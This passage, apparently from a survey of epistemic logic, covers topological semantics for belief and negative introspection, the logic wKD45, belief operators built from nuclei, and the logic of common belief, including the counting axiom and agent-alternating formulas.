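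Knowledge in this sense satisfies truth and positive introspection, because Int A is a subset of A and equals its own interior. J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski proved in 1944 that S4 is the logic of all topological spaces. The relational models of S4 are a special case, in which a set is open if no arrow leads out of it. In the ozone model, {a} is open but {b} is not, so evidence can establish that the ozone layer is disintegrating but not that it is intact.

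### A belief with an edge

Under Stalnaker's definition, Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp, the agent believes A at the worlds in Cl(Int A). This does not work on the real line, because 0, the point where the river is exactly at the mark, belongs to the closure of the positive numbers and to the closure of the negative ones. At 0, Ann would therefore believe both that the river is above the mark and that it is below it.

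Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, in *The Topology of Full and Weak Belief*, avoid this by taking the interior once more:

BA = Int(Cl(Int A))

In terms of knowledge, this is Bp ↔ K¬K¬Kp. The agent believes p exactly when she knows that, for all she knows, she knows p. Apart from K itself, this is the only combination of K and ¬K¬ that satisfies the distribution axiom in S4. In S4.2 it is equivalent to Stalnaker's definition.

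Under the new definition, BA can include points missing from A. If A consists of all the numbers between 0 and 2 except 1, then BA also includes 1, so at level 1 Ann believes A although it is false.

Now let A be the proposition that the river is above the mark.

| Proposition | Levels at which it is true |
|---|---|
| A | above 0 |
| BA | above 0 |
| ¬BA | 0 and below |
| K¬BA | below 0 |
| B¬BA | below 0 |

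At 0 Ann does not believe that the river is above the mark, but she neither knows nor believes that she lacks this belief, so axiom 5 and its strong version both fail there. If the river were a millimetre below the mark, a precise enough reading would show that it was below, and she would know that she did not believe A. At 0 no reading is precise enough, because every interval around 0 includes positive levels, where she believes A.

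### Believing that one is introspective

The same thing happens in every topological space and for every proposition A.

1. BA is open, since it is an interior. The set ¬BA is its complement.
2. The complement of an open set contains its own closure, so Cl(Int ¬BA) lies inside ¬BA. Taking the interior again therefore gives nothing beyond Int ¬BA. So B¬BA and K¬BA are both equal to Int ¬BA.
3. Axiom 5 therefore fails for A at exactly the worlds that are in ¬BA but not in its interior. These worlds form the boundary of BA.
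4. The boundary of BA has an empty interior. Any non-empty open set inside it would contain a world in the closure of BA and would therefore overlap BA. But no world on the boundary is in BA.
5. So the set of worlds where the axiom holds for A is open, and its closure contains every world. By the definition of belief, the agent believes ¬BA → B¬BA at every world. ∎

By step 2, whenever the agent believes that she lacks a belief, she knows that she lacks it. By step 5, she believes that she satisfies negative introspection even where she doesn't. A similar argument shows that she believes BA → A at every world, so she is conceited even though axiom 5 fails.

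Step 5 concerns one proposition at a time. Every real number x is on the boundary of the set of numbers above x, so at every level of the river, axiom 5 fails for some proposition. Ann believes of each proposition that she would notice if she did not believe it, but at every level she is wrong about at least one. She is like the author in the preface paradox, who believes every claim in a book that contains a mistake.

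Topologists call a set *nowhere dense* if its closure has an empty interior, and often treat such sets as negligible. The boundaries in step 4 are nowhere dense, but a nowhere dense set need not be improbable. *Belief Modalities Defined by Nuclei*, an undated manuscript, describes an open set that one can build by listing all the fractions and putting an interval of length 1/4ⁿ around the nth one. Every interval on the line contains a fraction, so the closure of this set is the whole line, and everything outside the set is nowhere dense. Yet the intervals total at most 1/3 in length.

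Whatever the river's level, Ann believes that it lies in this set. If the level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that she is right is at most 1/3. So Ann can believe, in this sense, something improbable, and the levels at which she is wrong about her own introspection need not be rare in practice.

### Where all of Stalnaker's axioms hold

Strong negative introspection, ¬Bp → K¬Bp, requires BA to have an empty boundary for every A. A space is *extremally disconnected* if the closure of every open set is open. Baltag and colleagues prove that a space satisfies all of Stalnaker's axioms, with belief as Cl(Int A), exactly when it is extremally disconnected. On such spaces Cl(Int A) is already open, so the extra interior makes no difference. The logic of knowledge on these spaces is S4.2, and the logic of belief is KD45.

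The real line is not extremally disconnected, because the closure of the positive numbers includes 0 but no negative numbers, and so is not open. The natural numbers are extremally disconnected if the open sets are the empty set and every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. Any two non-empty open sets then overlap, so the closure of each is the whole space. The agent believes A if A leaves out only finitely many numbers, and she knows A if A is also true. Her beliefs are the same at every world, so she satisfies negative introspection. But she believes of each number that it is not the actual world, so at every world one of these beliefs is false.

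Gougeon, in *Basing Belief on Quasi-Factive Evidence*, interprets extremally disconnected spaces in terms of evidence. A piece of evidence is *quasi-factive* at a world if the world lies in its closure, which means that no true evidence rules out that piece of evidence. A space is extremally disconnected exactly when any two pieces of evidence that are quasi-factive at the same world overlap, so such evidence may mislead the agent but never conflicts.

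Gougeon doubts that evidence is always so harmonious, and gives an example with two clocks. Working clocks tick and broken ones are silent. When David hears a clock tick, he knows that it is right, but he draws no conclusion from silence. If both clocks are broken but show the same time, he believes that time is correct. If both are broken and one shows three o'clock and the other five, he has no belief about the time. But for all he knows, the clock showing three is working, in which case he would know that it is three. So he does not know that he lacks the belief that it is three, and by step 2 above he does not believe that he lacks it either.

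This is a plausible case of conflicting evidence, but David resembles Watson because he could have noticed that he heard nothing and learned from this that the clocks were broken. Then he would have known that he had no belief about the time. The example shows how the axiom can fail for someone who overlooks silence. It differs from Ann's case at the flood mark because she has overlooked nothing.

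### Learning something new

Baltag and colleagues moved from extremally disconnected spaces to all spaces because an extremally disconnected space can lose that property when an agent learns something. If she learns from an infallible source that P is true, the usual update deletes the worlds where P is false and keeps the remaining part of each open set.

The story of Watson and the two intruders is an example if both intruders can come on the same night. As before, each intruder causes a different noise, and Watson draws no conclusion from silence.

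| State | Intruders | Considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| a | human | a, t |
| b | dog | b, t |
| t | both | t |
| c | neither | a, b, c, t |

Every non-empty open set contains t, so the space is extremally disconnected. Suppose the state is c, and a reliable witness tells Watson that there was at most one intruder. This rules out t, and deleting t leaves the original model. As the last section showed, under Stalnaker's definition Watson then believes at c both that the intruder was a human and that it was a dog, so learning a truth has made his beliefs inconsistent.

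With the extra interior, he believes neither, but he still falsely believes that there was an intruder of some kind. State c lies on the boundary of {a, b}, so the definition treats it as negligible, even though nobody breaks in on most nights.

In the 2018 paper, Baltag and colleagues instead explore allowing only spaces whose subspaces are all extremally disconnected. Belief then satisfies KD45 before and after every update, but knowledge satisfies S4.3, which is stronger than S4.2. Gougeon objects that this restricts the models even further and adds an axiom about knowledge that has no independent justification. The restriction is also misplaced if evidence can conflict, because it excludes such cases instead of describing what the agent should believe in them.

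### The logic wKD45

Allowing all spaces weakens the logic of knowledge to S4 and the logic of belief to *weak KD45*, or wKD45. It keeps axioms D and 4, and replaces axiom 5 with

¬Bp → ¬B¬B¬Bp

If the agent does not believe p, then her believing that she does not believe p is compatible with what she believes. This is San's weak negative introspection, with belief in place of knowledge and "possible" meaning "compatible with what she believes".

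Baltag and colleagues prove that wKD45 is complete for all topological spaces. They translate each Bp as K¬K¬Kp and show that a formula is a theorem of wKD45 exactly when its translation is a theorem of S4. Completeness then follows from McKinsey and Tarski's topological completeness theorem for S4.

The logic also has relational models, which are serial and transitive. In these models, if w sees v, then w sees some z such that every world that z sees also sees v. Given seriality and transitivity, this condition is equivalent to a simpler one: if w sees v and v sees u, then u sees v. So every world the agent considers possible belongs to a cluster that no arrow leaves.

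In KD45 a world sees only one such cluster, but in wKD45 it may see several. Baltag and colleagues call a frame a *weak pin* if it has a single world outside the clusters and that world sees all of them. wKD45 is complete for finite weak pins. A small example is the earlier model in which w sees u and v, and each of these sees only itself. Axiom 5 fails at w, but the agent there still believes that it holds, because it does hold at both u and v.

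The three-world model from the first section does not fit wKD45, because u sees v but v does not see u. KD4 allows this model, so wKD45 lies strictly between KD4 and KD45.

Baltag and colleagues find the new axiom hard to interpret because it stacks three belief operators. The simpler condition on frames suggests a more readable version, in which we get the same logic by adding two principles to KD4: conceit, B(Bp → p), and B(¬Bp → B¬Bp). A wKD45 agent believes that her beliefs are true and that she notices what she does not believe, but either belief may be false. Rieger objected that KD45 requires agents to believe something the logic does not prove, and this objection applies to both of the beliefs that wKD45 requires.

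### Many kinds of belief for one kind of knowledge

In Stalnaker's system, what an agent knows determines what she believes. In *Completeness and Doxastic Plurality for Topological Operators of Knowledge and Belief*, Mormann (2023) finds this implausible and shows that it depends on strong negative introspection. Mormann's *weak KB* drops that axiom and keeps Stalnaker's others. It also requires belief to satisfy the distribution axiom and BBp → Bp, so an agent who believes that she believes p does believe p.

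These axioms only set limits on belief. Since knowledge implies belief, the agent believes at least what she knows. There is also an upper limit:

1. The last section's proof of Bp → ¬K¬Kp does not use negative introspection, so it still works.
2. By necessitation and the distribution axiom for K, KBp → K¬K¬Kp.
3. Strong positive introspection gives Bp → KBp. So Bp → K¬K¬Kp. ∎

Every belief operator that satisfies the axioms therefore lies between K and K¬K¬K, or in topological terms, between Int A and Int(Cl(Int A)).

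Mormann constructs the operators in between from *nuclei*. A nucleus N turns each open set into an open set that is at least as large, and the agent believes A at the worlds in N(Int A). The conditions on N match principles of belief:

| Condition on N, for open sets A and D | Principle of belief |
|---|---|
| A ⊆ N(A) | She believes what she knows |
| N(N(A)) = N(A) | She believes that she believes p exactly when she believes p |
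| N(A ∩ D) = N(A) ∩ N(D) | She believes a conjunction exactly when she believes both parts |
| N(∅) = ∅ | Her beliefs are consistent |

The last condition defines a *dense* nucleus. Mormann proves that weak KB is complete for topological spaces with a dense nucleus.

In the simplest examples, the agent ignores a fixed set of worlds. Suppose Ann ignores the possibility that the river is exactly at the mark, which is level 0. Her nucleus adds 0 to an open set and then takes the interior, so N(A) = Int(A ∪ {0}). She therefore believes that the river is not exactly at the mark, even when it is. When the level is exactly 1, she does not believe that it differs from 1, because she ignores only 0. In general, she may ignore any set of worlds whose interior is empty. She could ignore all the rational numbers or all the irrational ones, but not both, because no worlds would be left.

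A second example is the nucleus N(A) = Int(Cl A), which gives the belief operator of Baltag and colleagues. Under it, Ann believes at every level x that the level is not x. No fixed set of exceptions can produce these beliefs on the real line. If there were a number x she did not ignore, she would not believe at x that the level differed from x, and if she ignored every number, her beliefs would be inconsistent.

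We can order dense nuclei by how much they add to open sets. The nucleus that adds nothing is at the bottom and makes belief the same as knowledge. Int(Cl A) is at the top, by a theorem of John Isbell. Any collection of dense nuclei has a least dense nucleus above all of them and a greatest one below all of them. For example, the nucleus that ignores the rationals and the one that ignores the irrationals have a least nucleus above both, even though no set of exceptions corresponds to it. Mormann calls operators higher in the order riskier, since they allow more false beliefs, and sees no reason to prefer the riskiest one just because it is elegant.

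In Stalnaker's full system, strong negative introspection forces belief to be ¬K¬K, so the system leaves only one operator, not the two extremes Mormann describes.

People with the same knowledge can reasonably have different beliefs, and they often disagree about much more than borderline cases. These models, however, allow only very limited disagreement. The upper limit implies that an agent can falsely believe A only on the boundary of A. If the river is a metre below the mark, no operator in the family allows Ann to believe that it is above the mark.

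The choice of operator also makes no difference to our opening example. If A is the proposition that the river is above the mark, the lower and upper limits coincide for both A and ¬BA, so axiom 5 fails at 0 for every operator in the family. The choice does affect whether Ann realises that the axiom might fail. With the top operator, which represents a riskier kind of belief, she falsely believes at 0 that she satisfies the axiom for A. If she believes only what she knows, she does not believe this.

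### Belief and limit points

Christopher Steinsvold had earlier proposed a different topological account. A world x is a *limit point* of a set if every open set around x contains a member of the set other than x. The limit points of a set form its *derived set*. In Steinsvold's semantics, the agent believes A at x if x is not a limit point of ¬A, which means that some open set around x lies inside A, except perhaps for x itself. The agent then has true evidence that would establish A if we disregarded the actual world.

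This account gives the same result for the flood mark on the real line. Every interval around 0 contains numbers on both sides of it, so at 0 Ann believes neither that the river is above the mark nor that she lacks this belief. To get KD45, Steinsvold uses spaces in which every derived set is open and no set containing just one world is open. Baltag and colleagues show that all such spaces are extremally disconnected but that some extremally disconnected spaces are not of this kind, so their semantics provides more models of KD45.

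The two accounts differ about a level that has infinitely many exceptions near it. Let A be the proposition that the level is neither 0 nor one of the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. At 0 Steinsvold's agent does not believe A, because every interval around 0 contains some of these fractions. She believes A at every other level, so at 0 she believes that she believes A, although she does not. BBp → Bp therefore fails, and Steinsvold's operator does not come from a nucleus.

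Mormann shows how to turn the operator into a nucleus by applying it repeatedly. The first application removes the isolated points from the set of exceptions to A, and the next removes the points that have now become isolated. In the example, the first step removes the fractions and the second removes 0. Continuing until no isolated points are left, which may take infinitely many steps, gives what Mormann calls the *perfect nucleus*. This nucleus can be less risky than the top nucleus, as the Cantor set shows. The Cantor set is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after we remove the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. It has an empty interior but no isolated points. With the top nucleus, Ann believes at every level that the level is not in the Cantor set, but with the perfect nucleus she believes this only where it is true.

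Baltag and colleagues have two objections to Steinsvold's account. First, combining it with knowledge as interior makes knowledge the same as true belief, so a lucky guess would count as knowledge. Their own account avoids this. Let A now be the proposition that the level is not one of the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so that A is true at 0. With the extra interior, Ann truly believes A at 0 but does not know it, because every interval around 0 contains some of the fractions.

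The second objection is that Steinsvold's agent always has a false belief, because at every world x she believes that x is not the actual world. This favours the account of Baltag and colleagues less than it appears to, since Ann has the same false belief on the real line under the top nucleus, and so does the agent in their semantics on the natural numbers. The accounts differ when a world x forms an open set by itself, so that evidence can establish that x is the actual world. At x, Steinsvold's agent believes everything, including contradictions, while the agent of Baltag and colleagues knows that x is the actual world and does not believe that it isn't.

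## Common belief among fully introspective agents

Negative introspection can fail for a group even if every member satisfies it. Cp means that p is common belief in the group, as defined in the first section. Axiom 5 for the group is ¬Cp → C¬Cp, meaning that if p is not common belief, then it is common belief that p is not common belief.

### One mistaken member

Ann and Bob have planned to meet for lunch. Let p be the claim that the lunch is cancelled. Ann is always right about whether p is true. Bob always believes p, whether or not it is true, and he believes that Ann does too.

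| World | Ann considers possible | Bob considers possible | p | Cp | C¬Cp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | v | false | false | false |
| v | v | v | true | true | false |

Both agents satisfy KD45, since each has the same beliefs at the actual world as at every world they consider possible. At w Ann does not believe p, so p is not common belief. But Bob considers only v possible, and at v both agents consider only v possible, so p is common belief there. At w Bob therefore wrongly believes that p is common belief, so it is not common belief that p is not common belief. Bonanno and Nehring (1999), in *Common Belief with the Logic of Individual Belief*, use this model to show that axiom 5 can fail for groups.

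Ann's and Bob's arrows together lead from w to both worlds and from v only to itself. This is the two-state ozone model, with w as the state where the ozone layer is intact. The same arrows can describe either one person who overlooks her own ignorance or two introspective people, one of whom is mistaken.

A mistake like Bob's can easily arise. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2024) gives an example in which two agents look into a box at different times, and each sees the other look. The first sees the number 2. Someone then secretly subtracts 1, and the second sees 1. It is common belief that the number is less than 3. But the first agent also believes that the second believes it is 2. If she carries this reasoning through every level, she will wrongly believe it is common belief that the number is 2.

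Bonanno and Nehring (2000) point out that a group may lack common knowledge of what it commonly believes, even if each member knows what she believes. The lunch example shows this if Bob's knowledge rules out neither world. At v it is common belief that the lunch is off, but Bob does not know that this is common belief, because his knowledge does not rule out w.

### When the axiom holds for a group

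If the members satisfy KD45, the group satisfies axiom 5 exactly when nobody can wrongly believe that something is common belief. Bonanno and Nehring prove this as follows:

1. Suppose the group satisfies axiom 5 and p is not common belief. Then it is common belief that p is not, so every member believes this. By D, no member believes that p is common belief.
2. Conversely, suppose nobody can wrongly believe that something is common belief. If p is not common belief, Ann does not believe that it is. By her own negative introspection, she believes that she does not believe this.
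3. She also believes that if p were common belief, she would believe that it was, since this follows from the definition of common belief. So she believes that p is not common belief.
4. The same reasoning applies to every member at every world. So wherever p is not common belief, everyone believes that it is not, and this is itself common belief. ∎

An equivalent condition is that if one member believes that p is common belief, every other member believes it too. Members who satisfy this condition can still disagree about nearly everything else. In Lederman's two-state example of agents who agree to disagree, Ann is always certain of state 2 and Bob of state 1. Both states are reachable from each state, so p is common belief only if it is true in both. Common belief then satisfies S5, even though Ann and Bob are certain of incompatible things. Bonanno and Nehring, in *Intersubjective Consistency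 of Beliefs and the Logic of Common Belief*, describe the condition as not being "too mistaken" about common beliefs.

If nobody's beliefs can be false, each member's relation is symmetric, so any chain of arrows can be followed backwards. Ågotnes and Wáng (2020), in *Group Belief*, use this to show that common belief keeps the Euclidean property and so satisfies axiom 5. If x and y are both reachable from w, we can get from x to y by going back through w.

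Requiring true beliefs is a much stronger assumption for a group than for one person. Bonanno and Nehring explain in *Varieties of Interpersonal Compatibility of Beliefs* that this axiom makes it common knowledge that everyone's beliefs are true. For example, if Ann believes that Bob believes p, she must believe p herself.

Ågotnes and Wáng also consider *distributed belief*, which is what the members would believe if they pooled their beliefs. A group has a distributed belief that p if p is true in every world that all its members consider possible. For KD45 members, distributed belief satisfies axiom 5 but can violate D, since the pooled beliefs may contradict one another, while common belief satisfies D but can violate 5.

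### What speakers take for granted

Common belief matters in conversation because speakers rely on shared background information. Someone who says "I have to pick up my sister" normally takes for granted that she has a sister. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker 2002) starts from a simple picture in which a speaker *presupposes* whatever she believes to be common belief among the participants.

Presupposition can violate negative introspection even when the speaker's own beliefs satisfy it. Suppose Alice does not believe that p is common belief, but thinks Bob mistakenly believes that it is. Then she does not presuppose p. But she thinks Bob believes that she does presuppose p, so she realises it is not common belief that she does not. She therefore does not presuppose that she does not presuppose p.

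Presupposition and common belief obey different logics, although Stalnaker claims that their logics are the same. Neither satisfies axiom 5, but common belief satisfies conceit, C(Cp → p), as Stalnaker also notes, and presupposition does not. Suppose Alice believes that Bob thinks she wrongly presupposes that the bank is open. She then cannot take it for granted that if she presupposes that the bank is open, it is open, because she believes that Bob rejects this conditional.

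### The counting axiom

When every member of a group satisfies KD45, common belief satisfies D, axiom 4 and conceit, the principle that it is common belief that whatever is common belief is true. Its logic is therefore stronger than KD4, which does not include conceit. To see why conceit holds, suppose a world v is reachable from w. The last step to v follows some member's accessibility relation, and since that relation is Euclidean, it also relates v to itself. So v is reachable from itself, and if p is common belief at v, p is true at v.

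The logician Andreas Herzig conjectured that nothing else was missing, so that KD4 with conceit was the complete logic of common belief. Ågotnes (2025), in *Common Belief Revisited*, proves that the conjecture is false for a group of any fixed finite size greater than one. One further axiom is needed, and it depends on the number of members. For two agents, it is:

C((Cp ∨ Cq) ∧ (Cp ∨ Cr) ∧ (Cq ∨ Cr)) → (Cp ∨ Cq ∨ Cr)

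The part inside the first C is true when at least two of the three claims are common belief. So if it is common belief that at least two of them are common belief, then at least one of them is common belief.

To see why this holds for Ann and Bob, suppose that none of the three claims is common belief at w.

1. For each claim, some chain of arrows leads from w to a world where it is false.
2. There are three chains but only two agents, so two of the chains begin with a step by the same agent. Suppose Ann takes the first step on the chains for p and q, to x and y respectively.
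3. Since Ann sees both x and y from w, she also sees both of them from x. So from x we can reach a world where p is false and a world where q is false.
4. At x, then, neither p nor q is common belief, so at most one of the three claims is. Since x is reachable from w, it is not common belief at w that at least two of them are. ∎

The argument fails for three agents because each chain can begin with a different person. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol have planned a lunch for Thursday, but Ann believes it is on Monday, Bob believes it is on Tuesday and Carol believes it is on Wednesday. Each believes that the others agree with them about the day and that the day is common belief.

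| World | Day of the lunch | Ann considers possible | Bob considers possible | Carol considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | Thursday | x | y | z |
| x | Monday | x | x | x |
| y | Tuesday | y | y | y |
| z | Wednesday | z | z | z |

Let p, q and r be the claims that the lunch is not on Monday, not on Tuesday and not on Wednesday. At w none of them is common belief, because each of the three friends rejects one. But x, y and z are the only worlds reachable from w, and two of the claims are common belief at each of them. At x, for example, everyone believes that the lunch is on Monday, so it is common belief that it is on neither Tuesday nor Wednesday. So it is common belief at w that at least two of the claims are common belief, and the axiom for two agents fails. Without Carol in the group, Ann and Bob would have common belief that the lunch is not on Wednesday.

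The combined arrows in this example also show that the axiom is not a theorem of KD4 with conceit. World w sees x, y and z, each of which sees only itself. This relation is serial and transitive, and every seen world sees itself, but the axiom fails at w.

For n agents, the axiom concerns n + 1 claims. If it is common belief that at least n of them are common belief, then at least one of them is. The corresponding condition on frames is:

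If w sees n + 1 worlds, then w sees some world that sees at least two of them.

Any Euclidean relation satisfies this condition, because all the worlds accessible from w are then accessible from one another. Common belief therefore still satisfies two consequences of axiom 5, conceit and the counting axiom, although it does not satisfy axiom 5 itself. The counting axiom becomes weaker as the group grows, so a formula that names no agent can still distinguish a group of two from a group of three.

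### Why no further axiom is needed

Ågotnes proves that for two or more KD45 agents, KD4 with conceit and the counting axiom for that number is complete. Every formula that these axioms do not refute must therefore be true somewhere in a model with that many KD45 agents. For two agents, the proof starts from a standard model of the axioms in which a single set of arrows represents common belief. It then replaces these arrows with separate ones for Ann and Bob:

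1. Choose a world w where the formula is true. For each part of the formula that requires w to see a certain kind of world, choose one such world. Only finitely many are needed.
2. If more than two worlds have been chosen, take any three of them. By the counting axiom, w sees some world that sees two of the three. Replace those two with it. Repeat until at most two worlds remain. By transitivity, all the worlds chosen in step 1 can still be reached through the ones that remain.
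3. Give Ann an arrow from w to one of the remaining worlds and Bob an arrow to the other. If only one remains, choose another world that w sees, or use the same one for both if w sees no other.
4. Replace the world that Ann's arrow reaches with a cluster of copies, one for each world it sees in the original model. Ann sees the whole cluster from w and from every copy in it. From each copy, give Bob arrows to the world assigned to that copy.
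5. Replace each world that Bob reaches with a cluster in the same way, exchanging the roles of Ann and Bob. Continue without end, and do the same on the other side of w.

From any world, each agent now sees exactly one cluster, so both satisfy KD45. Step 4 needs conceit because moving between copies of a world corresponds to an arrow from that world to itself. Together, Ann's and Bob's arrows reach everything the formula requires and nothing the original arrows did not reach, so the formula is still true at w.

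With more agents, step 2 stops when there is at most one world for each agent. Two agents then alternate on each branch, and beyond w, the other agents consider only the actual world possible.

The construction alternates between agents, so it needs at least two. For one agent, common belief is just her own belief, which satisfies KD45, and the weaker axioms are not enough because they don't imply axiom 5. The two-state ozone model satisfies all the weaker axioms for n = 1. They require that any two states accessible from a given state are both accessible from some third state that is also accessible from it. The state where the ozone layer is intact can play that third role for itself, since both states are accessible from it, but axiom 5 fails there.

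The logic has no counting axiom if the size of the group is left open or the group is countably infinite. Ågotnes reports that the complete logic in those cases is KD4 with conceit, so Herzig's conjecture is correct for them. If the members satisfy only K45, without consistency, the logic of common belief for a fixed number of agents lacks D but still has both new axioms.

Some logicians define common belief so that p must also be true at the actual world. Every world is then accessible from itself, both new axioms follow from the truth axiom, and the logic is S4. Ågotnes states this result for one or more agents, but it holds only for two or more. With one agent, common belief in p means that p is true and the agent believes it. This operator satisfies S4.4, a stronger logic discussed earlier in connection with defining knowledge as true belief.

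### When the members' own introspection matters

People reasoning about one another often need to consider what Ann believes about Bob's beliefs, but rarely what she believes about her own. *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?* (Ding, Holliday and Zhang 2019) gives the muddy children puzzle as an example. Two of three children have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees the others' foreheads but not her own. A parent announces that at least one child is muddy and asks any child who knows that she is muddy to step forward, but none of them does.

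The first muddy child can now reason about the second: "If I were clean, she would see two clean foreheads and conclude that she was muddy. She did not step forward, so I must be muddy." This argument uses the first child's beliefs about the second child's beliefs, but neither child has to consider her own beliefs. Ding and colleagues derive the conclusion in K, without either introspection axiom.

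To make the point general, they define *agent-alternating* formulas, in which two belief operators for the same agent are never nested without another agent's operator between them. B₁ stands for Ann's belief and B₂ for Bob's.

| Formula | Meaning | Agent-alternating? |
|---|---|---|
| B₁B₂p | Ann believes that Bob believes p | yes |
| B₁B₂B₁p | Ann believes that Bob believes that she believes p | yes |
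| B₁B₁p | Ann believes that she believes p | no |
| B₁(B₂p ∧ B₁q) | Ann believes that Bob believes p and that she believes q | no |

Ding and colleagues prove that K and K45 have the same agent-alternating theorems, and so do KD and KD45. Adding axioms 4 and 5, together or separately, therefore proves nothing new of this kind. The proof turns any model of KD into a model of KD45 without changing the truth of any agent-alternating formula:

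1. Take as the new worlds all finite routes through the old model in which consecutive steps belong to different agents. The same basic sentences are true at a route as at the world where it ends.
2. If a route ends with a step by Ann, give every other agent arrows to the routes that extend it by one of that agent's steps.
3. Give Ann arrows from that route to exactly the routes she saw before her last step.
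4. In an agent-alternating formula, the next operator inside one of Ann's belongs to someone else. So the arrows drawn in step 3 make no difference to whether the formula is true.
5. After any step of Ann's, she sees exactly what she saw before it. Her relation is therefore transitive and Euclidean, and the same holds for the others. ∎

Even with the theorem, introspection affects what agent-alternating formulas can describe. If the agents satisfy both axioms, every formula is equivalent to an agent-alternating one, because we can reduce their beliefs about their own beliefs to ordinary beliefs. If they do not, an agent-alternating description can be incomplete. Ding and colleagues give pairs of models that satisfy the same agent-alternating formulas but differ in what Ann believes about her own beliefs.

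### Where the result fails

The result does not hold for knowledge. Whatever Bob knows is true, so a statement about Bob's knowledge of what Ann knows also tells us what Ann knows. The introspection axioms therefore have agent-alternating consequences, such as these:

- From axiom 4: K₁p → K₁¬K₂¬K₁p. If Ann knows p, she knows that Bob does not know that she doesn't.
- From axiom 5: ¬K₁p → K₁¬K₂K₁p. If Ann does not know p, she knows that Bob does not know that she does.

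The first formula fails in the earlier tree example if we add Bob, who always knows the tree's height and what Ann knows about it. When the tree is 3 units tall, Ann knows that it is not 5. But she considers it possible that the tree is 4 units tall, in which case she would not know that it is not 5, and Bob would know that she does not. The second formula fails in the ozone model if we again let Bob know everything. When the ozone layer is intact, Ann does not know that it is disintegrating, but she considers possible a state in which she knows that it is and Bob knows that she knows.

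Ding and colleagues recover a result for knowledge by forbidding an agent's operator from occurring, at any depth, inside another operator for the same agent. For these *agent-nonrepeating* formulas, everything S5 proves already follows from K and the truth axiom. The restriction is severe because, with two agents, such a formula can describe what Ann knows about Bob's knowledge, but not what she knows about his knowledge of hers.

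For belief, the result fails once the language includes common belief. Even if C is the only operator in a formula, its definition includes Ann's beliefs about her own beliefs, so the proof above no longer works. Axiom 5 then has the following consequence:

(¬B₁p ∧ ¬B₁¬p) → ¬C(p → Cp)

If Ann has no view on whether p is true, it is not common belief that p, if true, is common belief. Ann considers possible one world where p is true and another where p is false. By axiom 5, the second world is accessible to her from the first, so at the first she does not believe p. She therefore considers possible a world where p is true but not common belief.

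Without axiom 5, this can fail. Suppose everyone at w considers x and y possible, everyone at x considers only x possible, and everyone at y considers only y possible. Let p be true only at x. At w, Ann has no view on p. But p is common belief at x and false at y, so at w it is common belief that if p is true, then p is common belief. Ding and colleagues use this model to show that KD does not prove the formula. The model is also transitive, so KD4 does not prove it either, and a group of KD4 agents can differ from a group of KD45 agents in what they commonly believe about matters of fact.

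Axiom 4 also makes a difference if C can apply to formulas about individual beliefs and the group is finite. Suppose Ann believes p, Bob believes both p and that Ann believes p, and it is common belief that Bob has these two beliefs. If the agents satisfy axiom 4, p is then common belief, because it holds at the end of every chain of arrows. If the chain ends with a step by Bob, p holds there because Bob believes p. If it ends with one or more steps by Ann, transitivity reduces them to one, and p holds there either because Ann believes p or, if a step by Bob comes first, because Bob believes that she does. Without axiom 4, Ann may believe p without believing that she believes it, and p need not be common belief.

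Ding and colleagues propose an agent-alternating version of common belief, which leaves out agents' beliefs about their own beliefs. For agents who satisfy axiom 4, it is equivalent to the ordinary version, because transitivity reduces consecutive steps by the same agent to one. For other agents it can require less. Ding and colleagues show that it is still enough for an important result about games. Rational players who have this weaker common belief in one another's rationality choose only strategies that survive the repeated removal of strictly dominated ones, even if they do not believe that they themselves are rational.
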